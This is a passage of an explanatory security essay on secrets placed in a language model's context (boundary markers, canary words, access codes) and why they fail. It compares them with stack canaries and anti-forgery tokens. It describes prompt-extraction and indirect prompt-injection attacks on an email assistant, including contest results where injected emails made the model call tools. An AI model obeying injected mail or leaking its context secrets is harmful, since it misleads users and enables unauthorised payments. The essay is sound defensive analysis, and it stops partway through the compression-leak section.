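# Secrets placed in a language model's context as integrity checks, and how they leak

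## What a model's context is and why secrets are put in it

Developers who build products on large language models write the model's instructions in ordinary language. The model reads these instructions in its context, along with the user's messages, web pages, emails, files and anything else the product passes to it. Some of that material may come from attackers who want the model to do things the developer has forbidden. Developers can respond by adding secrets to the context. They may surround outside material with a random string, plant a word that no proper reply should contain, or tell the model to ask for a password before it acts. Each secret is an integrity check, meant to show or help ensure that nobody has taken over the model's behaviour. Each is also a context secret, which is a string or rule that relies on attackers not knowing it to provide protection, even though the model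 can always see it.

A model's context is the full text that the model receives for one reply, including any documents the application has retrieved and any results that tools have returned. For example, staff in a company's accounts office might use an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, draft answers and occasionally pay an invoice, which it does by calling a payment tool. For each reply, the application builds a context that begins with the system prompt, the developer's instructions, which staff do not normally see. The conversation so far, the new request and the relevant emails follow.

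The developer has put three secrets into this context. The first is a boundary marker, a random string that the application generates anew for each request and that appears before and after every email. The system prompt tells the model to treat text between two markers as mail to read and never as orders. The second is a canary word, another random string, which is in the system prompt with an instruction never to repeat it. An ordinary program searches each outgoing reply for that word and holds back any reply that contains it. The third is an access code, which the finance manager knows. The system prompt forbids payment until the person asking has typed the code, and it must include the code so that the model can check what people type.

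The emails are untrusted text, meaning any part of the context that an attacker could have written. Mail from inside an organisation can be untrusted too. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes the same malicious instruction arriving once from outside an organisation and once from an attacker inside it, whose mail the system's policy treats as trusted. The policy changes which defences apply to the second email but doesn't make it safe.

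### One sequence of tokens, and no parser

An application usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and content. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes models, explains that software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model receives it. The software also adds special markers to show where each speaker begins or ends, and the model then continues the sequence. A model learns these markers in training. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers, and either model performs far worse with the other's. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

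Training also has to teach the model what the roles mean. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's (the system prompt of the accounts office), then the user's. Tool results and quoted or untrusted text carry no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some, so if an email orders a payment, the model should report the order without acting on it. OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully behave as it describes.

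Programmers have met a similar problem in SQL, the standard database language. A website that pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command may end up running that text as part of the command. Parameterised queries fixed this by setting the command's structure first and passing the visitor's text separately, so the database can treat that text only as data. This works because SQL has a grammar and a parser that tells code from data. Natural language, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), offers no such grammar, and a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, therefore has no equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C calls the comparison with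 SQL dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

An ordinary model doesn't separate instructions from data even in the vectors it uses to represent tokens. A word gets the same vector in the system prompt as in an email. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the vectors of data so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. In its tests, this improved the separation. For models without any enforced separation, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. The proof doesn't establish how often a model mistakes the source of a passage in practice, which is a matter for experiment.

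In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the role of each token from a model's internal activations. They used identical web passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the model's reasoning passages scored an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. With every tag removed, they scored 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, they still scored 85%, against 2% for "user". The style of the text affected its predicted role more than the tags did, and further models showed the same tendency.

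A harmless everyday task gives a similar picture. People often paste a text into a chat, ask for an edit and then type a remark of their own underneath. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, built 300 such cases and counted how often a model worked the remark into the edited text. All 20 models did so at least sometimes, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. A blank line before the remark helped none of them. Markers around the pasted text, each with a short suffix that the text itself did not contain, brought a significant reduction in 19 of the 20:

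| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers plus an instruction to leave out text outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

This is evidence that a marker helps a model identify where one text ends and another begins. But nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead the model, whereas the accounts office uses its marker against people who are. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

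Even if a model always knew where a sentence came from, no marker could tell it whether to follow that sentence, because that depends on the user's task. Suppose a document contains a request to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, as Chang and colleagues point out, the request is content to mention. If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the request is a legitimate command. Similarly, an invoice is largely a request for payment, and sometimes the staff want the assistant to pay it.

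### Using secrecy to obtain integrity

The accounts office wants the email assistant to have what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *system integrity*, and it tries to get this by keeping strings confidential. A system has integrity in this sense when it performs its intended function unimpaired, "free from unauthorized manipulation". NIST's *information security* glossary entry, which takes its definitions from US law, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. That definition of integrity fits the email assistant badly, because a successful injection makes the model depart from the system prompt without changing its text.

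Keeping the boundary marker secret helps the model tell mail from instructions. Someone who writes an email without knowing the marker cannot convincingly fake the end of the mail section, so the model has a reason to treat the whole email as mail.

The access code works like any password, in that knowing it is taken as proof of authority to pay. That proof is reliable only while unauthorised people don't know the code. An ordinary login program only compares the password, but the model that holds this code also talks with the people it should keep out and reads mail from them.

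The canary word checks integrity less directly. A model that follows its instructions never prints the word, so its appearance in a reply is a sign of both a leak and a departure from the developer's instructions. But a model can go badly wrong without printing the word. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) lists searching for a specific token, word or phrase among the common defences against prompt theft, but adds that such defences still lack rigorous proof. All three secrets must also be hard to guess, among other conditions.

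The word "canary" has other uses in this field, and three of them concern different problems:

- Researchers plant canaries in training data to measure memorisation. NIST credits Carlini and colleagues with the method: they inserted artificial, easily recognised examples into a training set and then tested whether they could get them back out of the finished model.
- Authors of benchmarks put a unique identifier in their files so that developers can find those files and keep them out of training data. Anyone may know the identifier.
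- Security teams leave decoy credentials, such as a false password or key, where an intruder would find them. The decoy alerts its owner when somebody tries to use it.

The accounts office's canary word is in the model's context, not its training data, and it can trigger an alarm only if a program reads the model's output.

### Two attackers

Two kinds of people might want to defeat these checks. One is a user, such as an employee without payment authority, who talks with the assistant, sees every reply and can keep trying. NIST calls this capability query access. If the user types the text that takes over the model, the attack is direct prompt injection. The other is an outsider who emails the office and has no further contact with the system. NIST calls this capability resource control, because the attacker controls a resource that the model will read. When the attacker's instructions arrive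 this way, in a document or a tool result, the attack is indirect prompt injection, and it often harms the user.

The access code and the canary word are the secrets most at risk from the user, because both stay in the system prompt across conversations and the model could reveal them in its replies. NIST defines *prompt extraction* as an attack that tries to divulge the system prompt or other normally hidden parts of the context. In one study cited in NIST's taxonomy, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. Extraction would reveal the access code. It should also trigger the canary filter, provided that the filter recognises the word in whatever form the model discloses it. A user can also try to persuade the model that this particular payment does not need a code, without extracting the code at all.

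The boundary marker matters less to this attacker. The user's messages already carry a user's authority, and the application replaces the marker at the next request, so it has little value by the time it reaches the screen. A developer who kept the same marker for months would lose that protection, since an employee could extract it and then send an email containing it.

The marker is the main obstacle for an outsider. It is there to contain the text that the outsider writes, and someone who sees no replies cannot learn it by asking the model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that put 839 people in nearly this position. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message that its user had not requested, but they never saw what the model wrote. The organisers explained how the defences worked, including one that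 put delimiters with a random suffix around the emails. They withheld the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the name of the assistant's email tool, to which they had also added a random suffix so that nobody could find it by brute force.

About 29,000 of the 208,095 distinct prompts in the collection still made the model call the tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those also got past whichever defence was active. The contestants did not need to know the tool's name, because the model had it in its context and supplied it. After each attempt, the organisers told them which objectives it had met, an advantage that a real outsider may lack.

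The access code can fail in the same kind of way. An outsider can't read the code, but an email might lead the model to pay without asking for it, or to treat the copy in the system prompt as if someone had supplied it. The canary filter would not detect this, because the attacker wants money and the reply need not contain the canary word.

How much the outsider sees also depends on what the assistant can do. If it answers senders automatically, forwards mail or opens web addresses, it may send parts of its context to the person who wrote the email. NIST describes demonstrations of such leaks through forwarded mail and through requests to an attacker's web address. An outsider who can receive text in this way can try to extract the code and the canary word as well as the marker.

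## What a secret must do to protect integrity

When someone gives the email assistant the right access code, the developer wants to conclude that a person with authority over payments typed it. When the right boundary marker follows an email, the model is supposed to conclude that the application put it there and that the email is over. Neither conclusion follows from the match alone. Both also need five premises:

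1. The attacker cannot guess the secret.
2. The secret stays unknown to the attacker for as long as it is valid.
3. Nobody can carry out the protected act without the secret.
4. Whatever checks the secret does so reliably.
5. The attacker cannot get whoever holds the secret to use it on the attacker's behalf.

The protected act is the act the secret guards. For the access code, this is a payment. For the boundary marker, it is ending the mail section, so that later text no longer counts as mail. The canary word fits awkwardly, because an attacker wants to keep it out of the reply. For the canary word, the third premise becomes that the model cannot leak its instructions without printing the word.

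Older defenses such as stack canaries (values a program checks to detect overwritten memory) and anti-forgery tokens (random values that tie a web request to the page it came from) depend on the same premises, and attackers have defeated both.

### Five ways to fail

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. A bank card's four-digit PIN shows how the first can fail. There are 10,000 possible codes, so five guesses at a randomly chosen PIN would succeed one time in 2,000. But people choose their own. FlowingData's *using the same four digit pin as others* (2025) describes Julian Fell and Teresa Tan's analysis of leaked data for ABC News. In that data, about one person in ten used the same PIN, and a thief with five guesses had a one-in-eight chance of success, 250 times the chance against a random code.

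Luggage locks provide an example of the second premise. Screeners at the US Transportation Security Administration can open some of these locks with master keys instead of breaking them. Consumerist's *Leaked Photo Leads To 3-D Printed Copies Of TSA’s Master Keys* (2015) reports that a Washington Post story of November 2014 at first included a photograph of seven of these keys. More than four years after the leak, Laughlin (2019), in *How thieves can unlock your luggage*, reported that investigators for the consumer group Which? could potentially open the locks on almost any bag in the world with a 3D-printed copy, even though the locks worked as designed and nobody had guessed anything.

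A burglar who climbs through an open kitchen window breaks only the third premise, no matter how good the lock on the front door is. The fourth fails when a doorman who is supposed to ask for the night's password opens the door after hearing a confident mumble over the music. The fifth fails when a caretaker with the only key to a storeroom keeps hold of the key but unlocks the door for a stranger in overalls who says they have come to read the meter.

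In these examples the lock, the doorman and the caretaker are separate, but in the accounts office one model holds the access code, compares it with what people type and calls the payment tool. A single misleading email could therefore make the last three premises false at once. Only the canary word is checked by an ordinary program.

### Adding up the chances

If an attacker succeeds, at least one premise must have failed. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are connected. This gives a simple piece of bookkeeping:

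> chance of forgery ≤ g/2ᵇ + leak + bypass + checking error + misuse

The secret has *b* random bits, so it has 2ᵇ equally likely values, and the attacker can make *g* guesses in total. The other terms are the chances that the secret leaks while it is valid, that the attacker succeeds without it, that the checker makes a mistake, and that the holder uses the secret on the attacker's behalf.

Cryptographers treat guessing the same way. A message authentication code is a short string that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the same key can check it. According to Dworkin (2005), in the NIST publication *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a random guess at an *n*-bit code has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding, and systems should limit the number of failed attempts for each key. Suppose a system retires its key after at most 1,024 failures and its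 users can tolerate about a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false message. The code then needs at least 30 bits, because 2¹⁰ guesses divided by 2³⁰ values is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Dworkin considers 64 bits sufficient for most applications.

The secret's bits have to be random to protect integrity. A four-digit PIN has a little over 13 bits if all 10,000 codes are equally likely. But against a thief who has a one-in-eight chance of guessing it in five tries, it protects a card no better than a code chosen at random from 40.

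Now suppose that the accounts office uses a random 32-bit boundary marker and that an outsider gets one guess. The guess succeeds with a chance of 1 in 4,294,967,296, or about 2.3 in ten billion. Suppose also that the marker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking while it is valid, and set the other three terms to zero for the moment. The leak term is over four million times larger than the guessing term. Making the marker longer changes almost nothing:

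| Random bits in the marker | Chance of one correct guess | Assumed chance of a leak | Upper bound on forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.001 | 0.001015 |
| 32 | 0.00000000023 | 0.001 | 0.00100000023 |
| 128 | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.001 | 0.00100000000 |

Lengthening the secret from 32 to 128 bits lowers the bound by less than one part in four million, while halving the chance of a leak lowers it by almost half.

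The sum is an upper bound, and the true chance can be well below it. For example, an attacker might learn a marker in time but fail to use it. The terms must also cover the same period. If each request carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, an attacker who waits for 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of at least one. Adding the chances for all 1,000 requests gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

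In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated attacker the secret that their system used to sign approvals. Requiring a signature then protected the system no better than having no defence.

An attacker can sometimes defeat an integrity check without learning the secret, even when the cryptography is sound. Dworkin warns that someone who intercepts a genuine message and its authentication code can send both again later, and the code will still be correct. This attack, called replay, works however long the code is. It falls under the bypass term because the attacker never learns the key. The usual protection is to include a message number, a timestamp or a single-use value so that the recipient can recognise a repeat.

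Of the five terms, only the guessing term can be calculated. A developer has to estimate the other four by testing the model and the software around it, and a failure rate measured against one set of attacks may not hold for another. For any secret of reasonable length, the guessing term is probably the least important, though it is tempting to quote because it is easy to calculate.

### Replaceable keys and hidden rules

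The second premise requires the secret to stay unknown, so a developer has to decide how much of the system must be secret. Cryptographers have had a standard answer since 1883, when the linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) summarises them. The second is that an enemy can steal the system without causing trouble, and part of the third is that users can easily change the keys. Kerckhoffs's principle is now usually stated as the rule that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

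Petitcolas concludes that in any security system, every secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make each one easy to replace.

The boundary marker meets this standard in theory. The developer could announce that the application puts a new random string around every email without helping an outsider predict the next string. Even if one marker leaks, the application replaces it at the next request.

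The access code can be just as random, but it is harder to replace, because someone has to change the system prompt and tell the finance manager. If nobody notices a leak, the old code could stay valid for months. The luggage keys are even harder to replace, because that would mean changing the locks on most of the world's suitcases.

A hidden rule is a different kind of secret. Suppose the office has received several false invoices for round sums, and the developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to hold such invoices for review. This may catch some fraud, but once the senders know about the rule, they can avoid round sums. No value of *b* makes sense for this rule, because the developer did not pick it at random from a large set of equally good rules. The application also can't generate a new rule for each request. Somebody has to think of another pattern that separates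 false invoices from real ones, and there may not be one. A sender can also learn the rule without any leak of the prompt, by noticing which invoices the office pays promptly.

A rule can protect integrity without being secret. For example, the assistant may be required to hold any payment to a new bank account until the finance manager confirms it by telephone. A fraudster who knows this rule still has to get past the manager. The rule can fail in other ways, such as the model not following it.

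OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, applies similar reasoning to the whole system prompt. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. On this advice, the accounts office should move the access code out of the system prompt, however random the code is.

Hiding a rule can still help, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works will probably need more attempts, and failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging tool calls and watching for failed ones, since attackers will likely have to refine what they send. But Kerckhoffs's principle rules out relying on the rule staying hidden. It also implies that testers should attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works, which researchers call an adaptive attack. If a defence has only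 faced people who didn't know about it, its good results may be due to their ignorance.

### The confused deputy

The fifth premise can fail even when the secret stays safe, and in the classic case nobody stole a credential. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language use in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler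 destroyed the billing records.

The user never had the right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the user's purpose. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and being unable to specify which one to use for a particular file.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Banning user output from the compiler's directory would also stop people with a legitimate reason to put it there. Banning it from the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban to each new one. The company let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they included fourteen logical operators.

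Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may access the object it names. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, and the compiler uses a separate ticket for its statistics. The compiler no longer has to work out whose authority applies, because each ticket both identifies a file and permits writing to it.

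In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence things that should be trustworthy. So Hardy's problem is one of integrity, even though it is usually described in terms of permissions.

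Either of the accounts office's two attackers could make the email assistant a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this attack in a way that fits the employee without payment authority. The definition uses a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an assistant for everybody's salary, and the assistant, which does have access, runs the query.

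The outsider has no account and attacks through injected text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says that in this case "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended", and lists credential theft as a separate threat. Keeping the access code secret guards against theft, but not against an email that misleads the model holding the code.

In the LLMail-Inject contest, the model supplied the tool name that the contestants lacked for about 14% of the distinct prompts, which gives some idea of how large the misuse term can be. A longer random suffix on the name would not have stopped these calls. The 14% is not the chance that any one malicious email would get the model to supply the name, because these were deliberate attacks and their writers could try again after a failure.

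A model is also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's user could influence only the file name, which arrived in a known place, while an email can affect which tool the model calls, whom it pays and how much. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. They argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call by considering who delegated the authority and where the content behind the request came from, not just whether the credential is valid. David C is more pessimistic about the model itself. He says developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the harm it causes.

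### Secret strings and reserved symbols

Capabilities also show that an integrity check does not always need a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder define a password as a secret string that authenticates someone's claimed identity, and anyone who learns the string can type it. But users cannot make a capability, or ticket, by typing, because the system provides no way to do so. A user who knows which file a ticket refers to therefore still cannot produce one.

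A boundary marker can also work without being secret. Suppose the mail software removes every # sign from incoming emails, and the application then adds a single # at the end of each one. Even outsiders who know this can't fake the end of an email, because any # they type is removed before the model sees it. The # is a reserved symbol, meaning one that outsiders cannot enter. It has no random bits, so there is no secret to leak.

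For a reserved symbol, the guessing and leak terms drop out of the sum. They are replaced by the chance that an outsider gets the symbol past the software, perhaps because the developer forgot to clean attachments as well as the emails themselves. That is an ordinary programming error, which a developer can test for and fix. The leak term for a context secret is much harder to test for and reduce, because it depends on what a model writes in reply to text that nobody has seen before.

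The last three terms do not change. Some systems reserve tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so an outsider cannot forge a boundary marked with them. The model may still follow an instruction on the wrong side of that boundary, because it has to learn what the reserved tokens mean. A parameterised query also needs no secret, but there the database enforces the separation between commands and data. Even genuine role tags can affect a model less than the style of the text does, as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

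## How stack canaries and anti-forgery tokens were defeated

A C program keeps data and control information side by side in memory, much as a model's context holds emails next to instructions. When the program calls a function, it reserves space on the stack, a region of memory for work in progress. That space holds the function's variables, including any buffer for incoming text. It also holds the return address, the place in the code where the program should continue after the function finishes. C doesn't check that incoming text fits its buffer. If the text is too long, the program overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chose the text can replace the return address and take control of the program. The Morris Worm made these buffer overflow attacks notorious in 1988, and people were still often finding new ones ten years later.

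### A canary beside the return address

*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) presented a defence that took under 100 lines of changes to GCC, a widely used C compiler. In a program compiled with this defence, each function starts by placing a value, the canary, between its variables and the return address. Just before returning, the function compares the canary with a stored copy. An overflow writes bytes in order, so it can't normally reach the return address without overwriting the canary. If the canary has changed, the program stops at once, because nobody can tell how much else the overflow has corrupted.

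Attackers can get past a stack canary check by overwriting the canary with the value it already had. According to slides from the University of Washington, StackGuard's first prototype used a fixed constant that was easy to copy. Its developers later built three better versions, and *StackGuard* (Wagle and Cowan, 2003) compares their weaknesses.

A random canary is a number that the program picks when it starts. It protects the return address only while the attacker can't guess or read that number.

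The terminator canary consists of four fixed, publicly known characters, each of which marks the end of a text for some of C's text-copying functions. An attacker who includes them to restore the canary also stops the copying before it reaches the return address. This works like the # sign that the mail software adds after removing it from incoming emails. It has a similar limit, because functions that copy raw memory don't stop at these characters.

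The random XOR canary combines a random number with the return address, so changing either one breaks the match. It is meant to stop attackers who may be able to overwrite the return address without crossing the canary. StackGuard offered it only in a version from mid-1999, but Microsoft's C++ compiler was doing the same calculation in early 2003.

Wagle and Cowan chose terminator canaries for their new version of StackGuard because nearly all stack overflows involved text operations, so a public value was enough and the canary didn't need to be secret. Propolice, a rival GCC extension that GCC later adopted, used random canaries.

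Cowan and colleagues tested the original tool against attacks on eight programs. Every attack succeeded against the unprotected program, and the canary stopped all eight, including two that exploited flaws made public only after the tool existed. But adjusted versions of the attacks on SuperProbe and Perl succeeded despite the canary. Both attacks overwrote data other than the return address, and the original versions had failed only because the canary changed the layout of memory.

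### Writing around the canary

A stack canary works only if nobody can take over the program without knowing the secret. The attacks on SuperProbe and Perl succeeded without the secret because the canary guarded only one way of doing that.

Newsham (1997) had raised this objection on the Bugtraq security mailing list before the paper appeared, noting that an overflow can also damage a function's variables and data stored elsewhere. The same day, Steve Bellovin recalled an early version of Unix in which the flag recording that a user had logged in sat next to an input buffer, so an overflow could let somebody in without a password and without touching a return address. Cowan (1997) accepted the point but replied that StackGuard stopped most of the attacks its developers had been able to obtain.

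Attackers also found a way to change the return address without overwriting the canary. *Breaking the memory secrecy assumption* (Strackx, Younan and colleagues, 2009) explains that attackers overflowed a buffer just far enough to change a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. When the program later used that pointer to write data, it wrote to the location the attackers had chosen. Propolice blocked this attack by rearranging each function's variables so that an overflowing buffer could no longer reach the pointers.

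Rearrangement only helps if the compiler gets it right for every kind of variable. In 2023, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-4039* described a gap in GCC's protection for AArch64, Arm's 64-bit processor architecture. The canary missed overflows in variables whose size the program sets at run time. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4039 gcc* explains that GCC put these variables in a different position relative to the saved values that the canary was supposed to guard. The overflows never reached the canary, so its randomness didn't matter. The gap affected every release of GCC at the time. The GCC project disputes that this was a vulnerability by itself, since an attacker still needs an overflow in the program, and calls it a missed opportunity for hardening.

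### Reading the canary

Random canaries also depend on the attacker being unable to read the program's memory. Strackx and colleagues showed how easily this assumption can fail, using a small server that asks for a username and repeats it in a greeting. The server copies the name with a function that limits its length, a common fix for overflows. But if the name fills all the space, the function leaves out the character that marks the end of the text. The server then reads past the end of the name, and its greeting includes the adjacent memory, where the canary is.

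The researchers took control of the server by combining this leak with an ordinary overflow elsewhere in it, restoring the canary in the process. The greeting also leaked an address, which let them defeat a second defence that places parts of the program at random addresses. Propolice made the attack easier by placing the buffers right beside the canary.

They admit that putting both flaws in one short function is a bit artificial, but a similar flaw had occurred in the logging program of the FreeBSD 3.2 operating system. In their demonstration, the server sent the secret to the attacker in an otherwise normal reply.

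### Guessing one byte at a time

A canary on a 64-bit system is eight bytes long, so guessing it all at once means choosing from 2⁶⁴ possible values. But *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) describes a known way to learn the bytes one at a time when a server has an overflow and automatically recovers from crashes.

Many servers pass requests to worker processes and replace any worker that crashes. If the server creates the replacement by copying itself, the new worker has the same canary as the old one. An attacker who can change a single byte of the canary learns from each crash that the guess was wrong. If the worker survives, the byte was right and the attacker can turn to the next one. Each byte takes 256 guesses at most, so the counts add up instead of multiplying:

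| Random part of the canary | All at once, at most | All at once, on average | Byte by byte, at most | Byte by byte, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes (64 bits) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2,048 | about 1,024 |
| 7 bytes (56 bits) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,792 | about 896 |

The lower row applies to Linux, where one byte of the canary is always zero. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker would take about 290 million years on average to guess a full 64-bit value all at once, but about one second to guess it byte by byte.

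The premise that the attacker cannot guess the secret failed here. The guessing term *g*/2ᵇ applies only if each wrong guess rules out a single value. On these servers, a wrong guess at the first byte rules out all 2⁵⁶ canaries that begin with that byte. The canary still has 64 bits, but the server's behaviour lets the attacker guess it as eight separate eight-bit secrets.

Cowan (1997) wrote that the canary was really hard to guess by brute force because the program picks it at random when it starts. But a worker that the server creates by copying itself skips that step and inherits the server's canary. Cowan and colleagues had also proposed that a program under attack restart with stronger protection, which would have ended the guessing.

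Bittau and colleagues recommend choosing a new canary after every crash. Guessing one byte correctly would then be of little use, because the next wrong guess would change the whole canary. The attacker would need to guess all eight bytes correctly in a row, which would restore the intended 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of success. They also suggest giving each request its own canary.

This repair doesn't cover every case. The database server MySQL, one of the attack's targets, did start afresh after each crash, but a flaw in its encryption library, yaSSL, could be exploited without touching the canary. The full attack succeeded against all three programs tested, taking under 4,000 requests and at most about 20 minutes for each.

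On nginx, a popular web server, the attack needed 846 requests to read the canary and the two values after it. The canary worked as designed on nearly all of these requests. The worker detected the change and stopped, and nginx logged the crash, but then it started another worker with the same canary.

### Why compilers still include canaries

Canaries remain useful because they add little overhead and because attackers usually need something extra to defeat them, such as a leak, an unusual overflow or a server that reuses the value. They also turn many attacks that would otherwise take over the program into crashes, which can still be a nuisance but give developers time to fix the underlying error.

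The alternatives to canaries have slowed programs more. Cowan and colleagues found that GCC, when itself protected by canaries, took about 7% longer to compile a program. They also built MemGuard, which makes the return address impossible to overwrite while a function is running. It uses no secret, and it stopped the attack on SuperProbe that had beaten the canary, but even the faster of its two versions made the same compilation take about three times as long. Checking every use of a buffer would stop overflows altogether, but Wagle and Cowan reported slowdowns of 5 to 30 times for two tools that did this. In 2014, Bittau and colleagues reported that newer tools made programs take up to twice as long, so they were still used mostly for testing.

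Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent these errors by design. But CS 161's *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a university textbook chapter, notes that C remains common because of existing code and concerns about speed. In 1997, another member of the Bugtraq list wished that vendors would review their code more aggressively so nobody would need "interim hacks". Cowan replied that operating-system vendors would probably keep shipping buggy code for quite some time.

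### Forged requests and the tokens that stop them

Websites have a different problem. Suppose the accounts office's finance manager is logged in to the bank's website and opens a malicious page in another tab. That page can make the browser send the bank a payment request. Browsers traditionally decide which cookies to send based on where a request is going, so the browser may attach the manager's cookie, which the bank uses to recognise a logged-in user. If it does, the bank receives a request with a valid cookie and makes the payment.

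In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site causes a user's browser to perform an unwanted action on a trusted site (Zeller and Felten, 2008, *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*). The attacker never learns the user's cookie. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, calls the browser a confused deputy. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, it has authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another.

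An anti-forgery token lets the bank tell the two requests apart. The bank puts a random value in a hidden field of its payment form, and the browser returns that value when the manager submits the form. The bank pays only if the value matches. The malicious page can send a request to the bank, but it can't get the value because browsers don't let one site read another site's pages. According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, many web frameworks add and check the field automatically. Developers still have to find every request that changes something and make sure the protection covers it.

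Login forms are easy to overlook when adding anti-forgery tokens. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) introduced login CSRF, an attack in which a malicious page logs the victim in to an honest site under the attacker's account. The victim may not notice and may then add a credit card to that account, as in Willison's (2008) PayPal example. Sites often tie a token to a user's session, but before login there may be no session to tie it to. The defense assumes that nobody can act without the secret, which is false wherever the site doesn't check for a token.

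Barth and colleagues found shortcomings in all three main defences of the time. The simplest alternative to a token was the Referer header, in which the browser names the page a request came from. Across 283,945 advertisement impressions, they found that networks often removed this header for privacy reasons; Willison puts the share at 3% to 11% of requests. A site therefore had to either turn away some honest users or accept requests without the header, which attackers could exploit. Networks removed custom headers, which a site's own scripts can add, from only 0.05% to 0.10% of requests, but ordinary forms can't send them.

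The Referer header reached servers often enough over encrypted connections that Barth and colleagues considered it reliable, particularly for protecting logins. For the longer term, they proposed that browsers send an Origin header, which would identify the site a request came from without revealing the exact page.

### Leaks through compression

A token can leak without anyone breaking the encryption that protects it on the way to the browser. In August 2013, Gluck, Harris and Prado presented the BREACH attack at the Black Hat security conference. It uses the length of encrypted pages, which encryption doesn't hide.

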